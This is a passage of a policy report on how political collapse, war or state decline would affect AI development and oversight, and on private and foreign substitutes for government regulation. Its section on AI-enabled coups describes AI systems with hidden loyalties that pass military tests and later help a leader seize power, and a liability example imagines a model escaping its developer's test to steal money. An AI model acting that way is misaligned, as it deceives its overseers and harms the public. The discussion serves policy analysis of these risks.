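Company guards and engineers handle most daily security, and a solvent company can keep paying them after a government falls, but they are outmatched by foreign intelligence services. RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that stopping the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. Those agencies vet staff, warn companies about spies and can arrest people, none of which a company can easily do itself. The thefts of Soviet uranium suggest that an employee who has lost both pay and prospects is at least as dangerous as a foreign hacker.

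### How long a loss of compute would set AI back

If a collapse removed a share $s$ of usable compute and the rest then grew by a factor $g$ each year, capacity would return to its old level after

$$T = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-s}}{\ln g}$$

years. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in each quarter's new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The example assumes that total capacity grows at the same rate, which fits the 2.6-fold growth over the past year in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Losing half of all compute would then cost $0.693/0.916$, or about 0.76 years, and losing three quarters would cost about 1.5.

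The answer changes a great deal if chip production suffers too:

| Yearly growth afterwards | Half of compute lost | Three quarters lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (as now) | 0.76 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 1.0 (no net growth) | No recovery | No recovery |

These figures still understate the delay from slow growth, because capacity would have kept rising without the collapse. Let $g'$ be the slower growth rate. After $t$ years, AI is behind its original path by

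$$D = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-s}}{\ln g} + t\left(1 - \frac{\ln g'}{\ln g}\right)$$

If half of compute is lost and compute then grows by a factor of 1.2 a year for three years, $D$ is 0.76 + 3 × 0.80, or about 3.2 years. Each year in which production stops completely adds a full year to $D$.

The formula is wrong in the other direction if a collapse destroys data centres but leaves the chip factories alone. At the current pace, factories make one and a half times the existing stock of chips within a year. If half the stock were destroyed, they could replace it in just over five months, provided someone had the money and buildings to use the new chips.

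Reallocating the remaining compute could also shorten the setback. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If they use 40% and half of the total disappeared, they could in principle keep as much as they had before by taking 80% of what remained, which would leave much less for everyone else who uses AI.

Developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months. If that trend continued, losing half of all compute would set progress back about four months instead of nine. It might not continue, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce these gains, and a collapse would also disrupt their work.

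### Regime breakdown in the United States

If an American president lost an election and refused to leave office, and the courts and Congress could not enforce the result, most government departments, utilities and companies would keep working, as they did in Chile in 1973, and the data centres would stay on.

Political collapse would slow AI development mainly by reducing investment. If new installations in the United States fell by half and nobody else bought the spare chips, world computing capacity would grow 1.96-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Each year at that rate would delay growth by about three months. Buyers in Europe, Asia and the Gulf would probably take many of the chips, so the delay would be shorter and more of the growth would happen abroad. Development might even speed up, because a ruler who wanted AI could override local bans on data centres and promise investors stability,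 and some would believe the promise.

A civil war would be much worse. Losing the entire American share of compute would set the world back about 1.4 years by the formula, or about seven months if Taiwan's factories kept running and other countries had somewhere to install the chips.

Emergency nationalisation becomes much easier once courts lose their power. In April 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful within two months. A president who ignored such a ruling could put officials in charge of an AI company in a day. The president would then control the company's buildings, chips and existing models, but building the next model would depend on researchers who could resign, emigrate or deliberately work badly.

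Nationalisation might better protect model weights from foreign spies, because soldiers and intelligence officers would guard them. Employees would be the greater danger. Some might copy a model to keep it from the new government, and others might sell one before they left. Outside testing would probably end, since a government that controlled both the developer and the testers would have little reason to publish bad results.

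### War or blockade around Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it could damage AI development even if neither great power collapsed. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and stores only a couple of weeks' worth of natural gas, which produces almost half of its electricity. A blockade could therefore stop the chip factories without anyone firing at them. If the blockade ended, production could restart within months, but a war would probably destroy much of the industry.

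Existing compute would survive in either case, so $s$ is close to zero and the delay comes from slower growth. If Arizona kept making 11% of TSMC's former output, and AI got the same share of it as now, world capacity would grow about 1.17-fold in the first year. After two years, AI would be about 1.7 years behind. The delay would be longer if no one outside Taiwan could package the chips, and shorter if governments diverted factories from phones to AI or turned to Samsung and Intel.

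President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that new factories will make enough difference in time, partly because of labour and water shortages. Nvidia's newest system also relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, so factories alone would not replace the island's contribution.

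*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that a war would mainly cause everyone to lose Taiwan's production, while China's own factories would suffer less. China would then gain ground slowly. If the American stock of compute stood still while Huawei kept making 4% as much as Nvidia does now, the American lead would fall from about sevenfold to about fourfold over two years. China's economy as a whole would also suffer more than the American economy, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply.

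The scarcity of chips might make AI slightly safer, because inspectors can track a fixed stock more easily than a growing one. But a war between the United States and China would strongly counteract this benefit. Both governments would want AI for weapons, intelligence and hacking, and either might commandeer data centres under emergency powers. They would also have far more reason to steal or sabotage each other's models. In May 2026 the two countries agreed that AI safety measures are important and planned official talks, which would be unlikely to survive a war.

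### Collapse in China

China's direct share of compute is small. Under the formula, losing a tenth of the world's total would delay AI development by about six weeks, and hardly any of that delay would affect American developers.

The indirect effects would be larger. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also supplies about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Hsiao (2026), in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*, cites a Bloomberg Economics finding that China's export boom depends on the construction of American data centres. If Chinese factories closed, the builders of those data centres would have to find finished hardware elsewhere.

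How long this would slow them depends on preparation. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but argues that mineral reserves and approved second suppliers could greatly reduce the dependence. Those measures are meant to protect against a hostile China, but they would work equally well if China collapsed.

Many Chinese researchers would try to leave, and the United States would be an obvious destination if it let them in. American AI companies are short of experienced people, so the newcomers would probably contribute more to research than émigré Soviet mathematicians did. Others might go to Singapore, the Gulf or Russia.

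China also produces most of the leading open-weight models. A collapse would make new releases rarer, which could reduce misuse, though every model already published would remain available. Models that Chinese companies had kept private could leak. A collapse would also remove the main argument against slowing down in the United States, where many people believe that any delay lets China catch up. American companies still might not slow down, because they also compete with one another.

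### Long decay without collapse

Governments can lose capacity for decades while still holding elections and collecting taxes. In this scenario, experienced officials leave, budgets arrive late and courts take longer. Rich states rarely collapse, so this is probably the most likely of the four scenarios.

Political collapse would barely slow AI development at first. Companies already supply most of the money and expertise, and some would benefit from an agency too weak to inspect them. Later, as public services began to fail, permits and power lines would take longer and universities would train fewer people. New data centres would gradually go to countries with dependable electricity and courts, though nothing would happen suddenly enough to force a company to leave.

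Oversight would suffer much earlier. The United States took four years to require licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the present rate, the world's AI capacity grows almost fortyfold in that time ($2.5^4 \approx 39$), and a slower state would fall further behind with every rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict controls would give the United States twelve times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, compared with a peak of seven times under a more permissive approach. Both estimates assume that officials can stop smuggling, so a weakened government might not achieve even the sevenfold lead.

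Nationalising an AI company would be legally possible but hard to do well. A government without AI engineers would have to leave the company's managers in place and rely on what they told it. Theft of model weights would also become more likely as counter-intelligence officers retired without being replaced, and a weak state might not discover a theft for years.

### Whether a collapse would buy time

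People who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe have some reason to see a benefit in political collapse. A large loss of compute would delay more powerful systems by months or years, and safety researchers and governments elsewhere could use that time. The delay would not require negotiation or any company's consent.

The opposing argument is that a collapse would slow the most careful developers while leaving dangerous capabilities in circulation. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI. Across a wider range of tests, Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). On the day of a collapse, anyone with enough hardware could therefore already run something close to the best models that companies had been selling a few months earlier.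 They could also remove its safeguards. (The gap to models that companies have not released is longer.)

The effect of a political collapse on AI oversight depends largely on how good that oversight was beforehand. The US government's testing centre is tiny and has no power over developers, so losing it would weaken oversight less than one might expect. Companies' own safety teams currently do more of the oversight, and they could survive a government's fall if their employers did. Losing the UK AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office would do more damage to public oversight.

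The length of the delay also matters. If chip factories stay intact, losing even half the world's compute would delay AI development by less than a year, and improved methods could shorten that to a few months. Long political decay would cause almost no delay. Only a long stoppage of chip production in Taiwan would cause a delay of several years, and it would probably come with a war that gave both sides reasons to cut corners.

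A delay is also worth more if people can use it. Safety researchers need compute, salaries and access to advanced models, which they would lose in a collapse. The pause that Amodei proposes would be short, but outside testers would work throughout it. After a collapse, development would resume whenever somebody had enough chips, under whatever rules their country had.

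## Governing AI without a capable national government

Private bodies could supervise AI companies where the national government is too weak to do so. They have policed other dangerous technologies, sometimes decades before governments did, and two American examples did not need a federal agency. In 1866 businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company to insure steam boilers. It sent out inspectors because it lost money whenever a boiler it insured exploded. In 1894 American fire insurers began paying for safety tests of electrical equipment at what became Underwriters Laboratories, and manufacturers came to want its mark of approval.

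AI companies sometimes restrain themselves. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), although no federal law required it to.

Private boiler inspection also had limits, because it did not cover owners who bought no insurance. Massachusetts tightened its boiler laws after an explosion killed 58 people at a Brockton shoe factory in 1905. A bad boiler endangered its owner's building, whereas much of the harm from an AI model would fall on strangers, and the developer would pay for it only if someone could force it to. Any substitute for a capable government therefore needs a way to deal with companies that refuse to take part, a source of funding, and legal backing.

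### Backstops for a government that falls behind

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US government could become unable to deal with advanced AI partly because it is slow to use AI itself. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and civilian agencies accounted for only a minority of federal AI contracts.

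Government agencies lag behind companies in using AI for reasons that include a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing rules, old computer systems and officials who risk more by trying something new than by leaving things alone. Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. Companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better, and when AI improves quickly, a fixed delay leaves agencies further behind each year. Suppose the best AI tools double in usefulness every year and an agency is always two years behind. When companies have tools worth 4 units, the agency has tools worth 1. Three years later the figures are 32 and 8, so the gap has grown from 3 units to 24.

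One possible result is what Vaintrob calls "state capacity collapse", in which the federal government is largely ineffective and vulnerable. That government would still control its territory, taxes and army, so the scenario resembles long decay much more than it resembles Somalia in 1991. Vaintrob proposes preparing several backstops for it:

- Independent auditors and evaluators could stand in for the government, with or without its authorisation.
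- Other countries, such as the Netherlands or the UK, could set up institutions to govern AI, alone or together.
- Safety specialists could work directly with AI companies on internal rules and help the companies coordinate.
- Researchers could develop technical safeguards that reduce risk whatever the law requires.

Vaintrob also worries about the opposite problem, in which a crisis pushes agencies to adopt AI in a hurry. Standby teams of outside experts could then join the government at short notice.

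Critics of the report objected that governments lack willingness more than competence. On this view, better software would not persuade politicians to regulate AI and might make them more reluctant, because an agency that depends on a company's models has a reason not to restrict that company. They also asked which disasters the standby teams could prevent, and pointed out that a more effective government can do more harm as well as more good.

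Later events give some support to the objection about willingness. CAISSI reportedly stopped publishing because officials ordered it to, though its staff may well have been able to continue. But competence matters too, because even a willing government needs people who can inspect a developer. The two problems also need different backstops, since private auditors could stand in for an incapable government but may be obstructed by an unwilling one.

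### Licensed private regulators

The most detailed design for private oversight is in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission. Some members come from agencies with AI expertise, and the president and Congress appoint the others.
2. The commission licenses private regulators that have the necessary technical and legal skills and are independent of the industry. Ideally it licenses several, so that they compete.
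3. Each regulator publishes safety and security standards. A developer can apply to one of them for certification or stay out of the system.
4. The regulator audits each certified developer once a year.
5. Certified developers gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) when other people misuse their models. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent loses this protection.
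6. The regulator can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards, and the commission can withdraw a negligent regulator's licence.

If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but usually not the company. They could still sue the company if the model escaped from the company's own test and stole the money.

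Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would have every company lose its protection when its regulator loses its licence, so that careful developers avoid a regulator with careless clients. The commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, however. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of Enron, only four large firms were left. Three years later, prosecutors settled a criminal case against one of them, KPMG, apparently in part because they feared losing another. A commission would face a similar choice if most leading developers shared one regulator.

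Ball thinks government agencies are badly placed to do this work themselves, partly because of lobbying. AI companies could influence a central regulator, and so could lawyers, health providers and media companies that want to slow down competing products. Agencies also adopt new technology late, which is a problem if overseeing AI requires using AI. Congress can underfund work that both parties support, as Ball says it has done with the bureau that enforces chip export controls. Companies may also be unwilling to give commercial secrets to an agency that could use them in an investigation.

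Ball does not see hiring as a problem unique to government, because by most accounts the American and British AI institutes had recruited able people. CAISI's small budget has since supported the argument about funding. UK AISI's testing suggests that a government body can keep up technically if ministers pay for it.

The framework would still need a fair amount from the state. A legislature would have to pass the law, and the commission would need enough expertise to judge whether a regulator is competent or merely persuasive. Ball says private donors could fund the regulators, and developers would presumably pay fees too, since the regulators would compete on cost. Developers that refused to join would remain exposed to lawsuits, so the value of certification depends on how many lawsuits it prevents. If courts were weak, developers would have little reason to seek it.

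### Who chooses the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to prevent this by assigning an auditor to each audit. The body would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and help fund the system with fees from companies that opt in.

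There is good evidence from pollution control that third-party auditing can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Many of these auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant emitted. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

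Pollution fell mostly at the worst-polluting plants, which the state regulator was most likely to punish. Honest audits of AI companies would probably also need someone who could act on them. Under an opt-in system, a company could avoid a strict auditor by not joining, unless a law or its customers required an accredited audit.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* decisions have made neutral oversight by agencies harder, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors instead. But the clearinghouse that assigns auditors to companies would also be a federal body, so a president might be able to control it in the same way and use the assignments to subtly reward friends.

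### Insurance and lawsuits

Insurers could push AI developers to be more careful without a new government agency, as they did with boiler owners. They would inspect developers and charge careless ones more, but only if they expected to pay for accidents, which depends on whether courts hold developers liable.

Suppose a precaution costs $c$ a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by $\Delta p$. The accident would do harm worth $H$, the developer could pay at most $A$, and the chance that a court would make it pay is $q$. Leaving reputation aside, the precaution saves the developer money only if

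$$c < q\,\Delta p\,\min(H, A)$$

For example, a precaution might cost $100 million and cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $250 million in expected harm, so it is worth taking. A developer certain to pay for the accident would have reason to take it. If the chance of having to pay were only 30%, the precaution would save the developer $75 million in expected payments, which is less than it costs. The developer would break even if that chance were 40%.

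A developer's limited ability to pay also weakens its incentive to prevent the largest accidents. A company that could pay only $50 billion would have no more financial reason to prevent an accident that did $1 trillion of damage than one that did $50 billion. Compulsory insurance would help by raising the amount available for compensation, provided insurers were willing to sell enough coverage.

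Ball doubts that courts can apply this pressure consistently. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. By the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left vaccine makers, day-care providers and some towns unable to afford or obtain insurance. Only about half of the compensation from tort lawsuits reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme.

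Extreme accidents are especially hard to insure because insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few to go on. When American companies began building nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 Congress added a government guarantee of $500 million. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. A few start-ups now audit AI agents and then insure them, but their policies are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

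Part of Ball's framework would also weaken insurance as a check on developers. If victims cannot sue certified developers over misuse, the developers need no insurance against it, and insurers have no reason to check safeguards against misuse. The private regulator would have to do all of that checking. Insurers would still have a reason to inspect how a company uses its own models internally, because Ball would keep developers liable for that use.

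### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

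Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The one-page document states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

Companies could easily refuse to sign. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. A company that writes its own rules is unlikely to write ones it would struggle to meet, and Rugaber and colleagues note that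 the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps.

The accord's main advantage is speed. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board review by then. Congress has not come close to passing a comparable law in that time. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and each company chooses its own auditors, an arrangement the Federation of American Scientists wants to replace.

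From July 2023, Joe Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies, with mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders could not check.

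The accord also depends on the government more than the term "self-policing" suggests. The companies agreed the December dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. If the White House lost interest, the companies' main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

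Some legal risk would remain. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements, which matters more for Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to have "robust" controls. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

### Employees and competition law

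AI companies depend on employees whom they cannot easily replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Staff can therefore force a company to change course, but in this case they overruled the directors who were supposed to supervise it. Nobody has to fund this kind of pressure, though employees risk their careers and may need whistle-blower laws to protect them.

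In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They know their employers' incentives well, so their appeal is some evidence that companies cannot manage a slowdown by themselves, since a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to overtake it.

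Companies that slow AI development together risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

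The subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. A private pact to delay training would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban as a safety measure. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

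Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from regulators ("AI & Antitrust", November 2026). Sharing safety information carries less legal risk than agreeing on a delay, particularly if companies share it through an intermediary. Ball notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already plays this role. A joint pause would slow AI more than any other voluntary measure, but companies would probably need the government's permission for it.

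### Regulators in other countries

Foreign governments can put more pressure on American developers than private auditors can. The EU AI Office, for example, has legal powers, and European taxpayers pay for their use. The Netherlands, which Vaintrob suggests as a home for a new institution, has influence through export licensing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs government licences to export the machines.

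A developer can escape some of this pressure by giving up the market. Apple and Meta both held back AI products from the EU in 2024, citing its rules. Foreign regulators also have little control over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. The US government can retaliate too, as Trump threatened to do in August 2025 with tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

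### Which substitutes survive a breakdown

| Substitute | If a company refuses | Who pays | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditors hired by developers** | Little, unless customers object | The developer | Contract law |
| **Licensed private regulators** | It stays exposed to misuse lawsuits | Private funders and probably developers | A statute, a commission and tort courts |
| **Evaluation clearinghouse** | Little, while joining is optional | Participating companies | Federal accreditation |
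| **Insurance** | It bears its own losses | Developers, through premiums | Liability law and solvent insurers |
| **White House accord** | Bad publicity and the president's displeasure | Each company | Mostly reputation |
| **Employee pressure** | Staff may resign or speak out | Employees, through lost pay | Employment and whistle-blower law |
| **Regulators abroad** | It may lose a foreign market | Foreign taxpayers | Foreign law and courts |

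Almost all of these arrangements would survive a government breakdown. Auditors' contracts would continue through a funding lapse. Most liability cases would too, because state courts hear the great majority of tort claims. Ball's commission might be unable to issue new licences, but existing ones would remain valid. The clearinghouse could keep assigning auditors if Congress let it spend its fees without a yearly appropriation. The accord would be weaker than usual if the officials who follow it were on leave or trying to keep their jobs.

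A regime breakdown would most damage the substitutes closest to the government. A ruler who controlled the commission could revoke a strict regulator's licence and expose its clients to lawsuits in friendly courts. The ruler would also decide what the accord meant. Auditors could still test models, but might not dare to publish the results. Insurers could not predict verdicts and would probably stop offering cover, as many did in the 1980s. Foreign regulators would keep their power over companies that sold abroad, but not over one that the ruler had nationalised for domestic use.

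A state collapse would leave very little in place within the country. Somalia is the best evidence that private arrangements can still work. *Better Off Stateless* (2007), by the economist Peter Leeson, compared 18 measures of welfare before and after the government fell and found that nearly all had improved. Private telephone and money-transfer companies did well. But the comparison was with a predatory dictatorship, and customers who disliked one of these companies could switch to another. The companies' success is little evidence that anyone could have stopped a profitable business that endangered strangers.

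In November 2001 the United States stopped Al-Barakaat, Somalia's largest money-transfer business, by freezing its assets over alleged links to terrorism. American investigators later found little evidence for the allegation. Foreign governments could put similar pressure on an AI developer that fled a collapsing country, because it would still need chips, banks and customers. But they would need to have the laws and staff ready. The EU could not fine a model provider under the AI Act until more than five years after the European Commission proposed the law.

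## How AI could strengthen or weaken governments in turn

AI's effects on a government partly determine how well that government can oversee the next generation of AI. AI can add to state capacity by helping tax officials and inspectors get more done. But a ruler could also use AI to replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order, and workers who lose out to AI may vote for politicians who weaken the civil service.

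### Tax, inspection and enforcement

AI helps most where a government holds more records than its staff can read. The US tax agency uses simple software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because fixed rules are enough to check their returns. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) partly blame this software for the high audit rate among recipients, especially Black single mothers. They think more capable AI could ignore trivial discrepancies and work through the complicated returns of high earners.

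AI could also help inspectors. An agency that can visit a few hundred factories a year could have AI read the records of every factory it oversees and suggest which ones to visit. A small AI testing centre could use models to search a developer's logs.

Better detection doesn't guarantee better enforcement. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently on the results because it had no clear process for following up.

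### How far US agencies have adopted AI

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts the AI uses that federal agencies report each year. The total rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, but most of the growth was in large agencies:

| Agency size | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses in 2024 | Average uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
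| **Large (more than 15,000 staff)** | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| **Midsize (1,000 to 14,999)** | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| **Small (under 1,000)** | 11 | 4 | 5 |

These figures are a rough guide at best. A chatbot for a whole department and a tool for one office each count as one use, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software. The Defense Department is exempt from reporting. Among uses with a reported stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

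Brookings identifies four main barriers:

- Agencies lack technical staff. Fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs they have advertised since 2016 mention AI skills. Many of the AI specialists they hired in 2024 were still on probation when the government cut its workforce in 2025, which made them easier to dismiss.
- Officials avoid risk, and often experiment only if a supervisor explicitly lets them.
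- Budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Getting permission to survey users can take another six to nine months.
- The public is sceptical of AI and distrusts the government.

These findings fit Vaintrob's argument that agencies are falling behind companies. They also suggest that a weak state will struggle to use AI to become stronger, because it would first need skilled staff and flexible budgets.

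Documented safeguards have not kept up with adoption. In 2025 agencies classed 445 uses of AI as high-impact, meaning AI output was the principal basis for a consequential decision. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies lacked safeguards or only failed to document them.

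### The narrow corridor

A state that uses AI well could also become overbearing. Acemoglu and Robinson, whose framework Bullock and colleagues adopt, describe liberty as a narrow corridor between two kinds of state. The "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to suppress its citizens, while the "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A country stays in the corridor only while the state and organised society balance each other. That balance is difficult to maintain because both keep trying to gain power and new technology can favour either.

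Bullock and colleagues ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. They define AGI as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A government can regulate only what it can measure, and AGI would let it measure far more. For example, the government could analyse every camera feed live instead of checking recordings after someone reported a crime.

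Cheap monitoring could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them with discretion. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police rarely penalise them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the US road-safety regulator could see every instance, and Tesla had to recall the software in 2022. Perfect enforcement might push legislators to repeal bad laws, but it could make those laws oppressive until they are repealed.

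Automation could also concentrate power within the government. If AI systems do the work of thousands of officials, the few people who control those systems make decisions that used to involve many.

AI could also push a country towards the absent Leviathan. If citizens and companies adopt AI faster than the government does, they could hide money in structures too complicated for officials to follow, create false identities or overwhelm agencies with the activity of billions of AI agents.

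The corridor theory is hard to test because nobody can measure how close a country is to either edge, and a strong state and a weak one can both count as confirmation. But the theory is useful for thinking about state capacity, because it implies that the danger of a stronger state depends on whether the rest of society gains strength as well.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most extreme form of this danger. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. During South Korea's martial law crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which may have prevented something much worse. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

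- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which pass the military's tests and later help the company's leader take power. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next generation they help to design.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

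A simple calculation shows why the number of human accomplices matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of $n$ people, and each has a probability $p$ of refusing or warning others. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 5%. If obedient AI systems replace 90 of them, it rises to about 74%. Real soldiers' decisions are not independent, because they watch what their comrades do, but replacing people still leaves fewer opportunities for someone to object.

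A successful coup of this kind would be a regime breakdown in which the state kept its capacity, as Chile's did in 1973. It might be harder to reverse, because strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little against a government that did not need workers.

The scenario assumes AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. No military is yet close to replacing most of its soldiers with AI. Forethought expects careful testing before armies deploy such systems, but worries that competition with rival powers could cut that testing short.

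### Checks as a form of capacity

The main reason to object to building state capacity without restraints is the risk of surveillance and coups. But legislatures, courts and auditors are part of the state, and they need capacity too. A judge who can establish whether an agency's AI system broke the law helps carry out the legislature's decisions, as a tax inspector does.

Oversight can work even when the overseer knows less than the body it oversees. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws this lesson from American administrative law. Congress gives an agency a limited purpose, and courts require the agency to give its real reasons and consider all the evidence. A judge may not know how much of a chemical is safe to drink, but can still see that the agency ignored half the studies. Caputo suggests similar rules for AI systems that help govern, such as requiring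 them to explain their decisions and respond to public comments.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes more specific proposals. Government AI systems would have to follow the law even when an official told them to break it, which would restore some of the protection that now comes from human staff refusing illegal orders. Agencies would keep full logs of how they use AI, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would gain more capacity to examine military and intelligence uses. Lawmakers and judges would also get their own AI tools and technical advisers.

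American law provides little of this. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time. AI companies often can't see how agencies use their models, because contracts forbid them to keep the data. But Congress has to pass military and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach rules to these bills. Members will have more reason to do so from January 2027, when the president's opponents control both chambers.

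Forethought concedes that some rules would slow adoption, which could leave a democracy weaker than its foreign rivals. Checks could also come too late. In 2025, 54% of the Justice Department's reported AI uses supported law enforcement. If law enforcement agencies gain capacity years before the courts and Congress do, a plan to strengthen oversight will not help much. The case for building checks as well as capacity is therefore convincing only if both arrive at about the same time.

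### Why fewer visible failures need not mean safety

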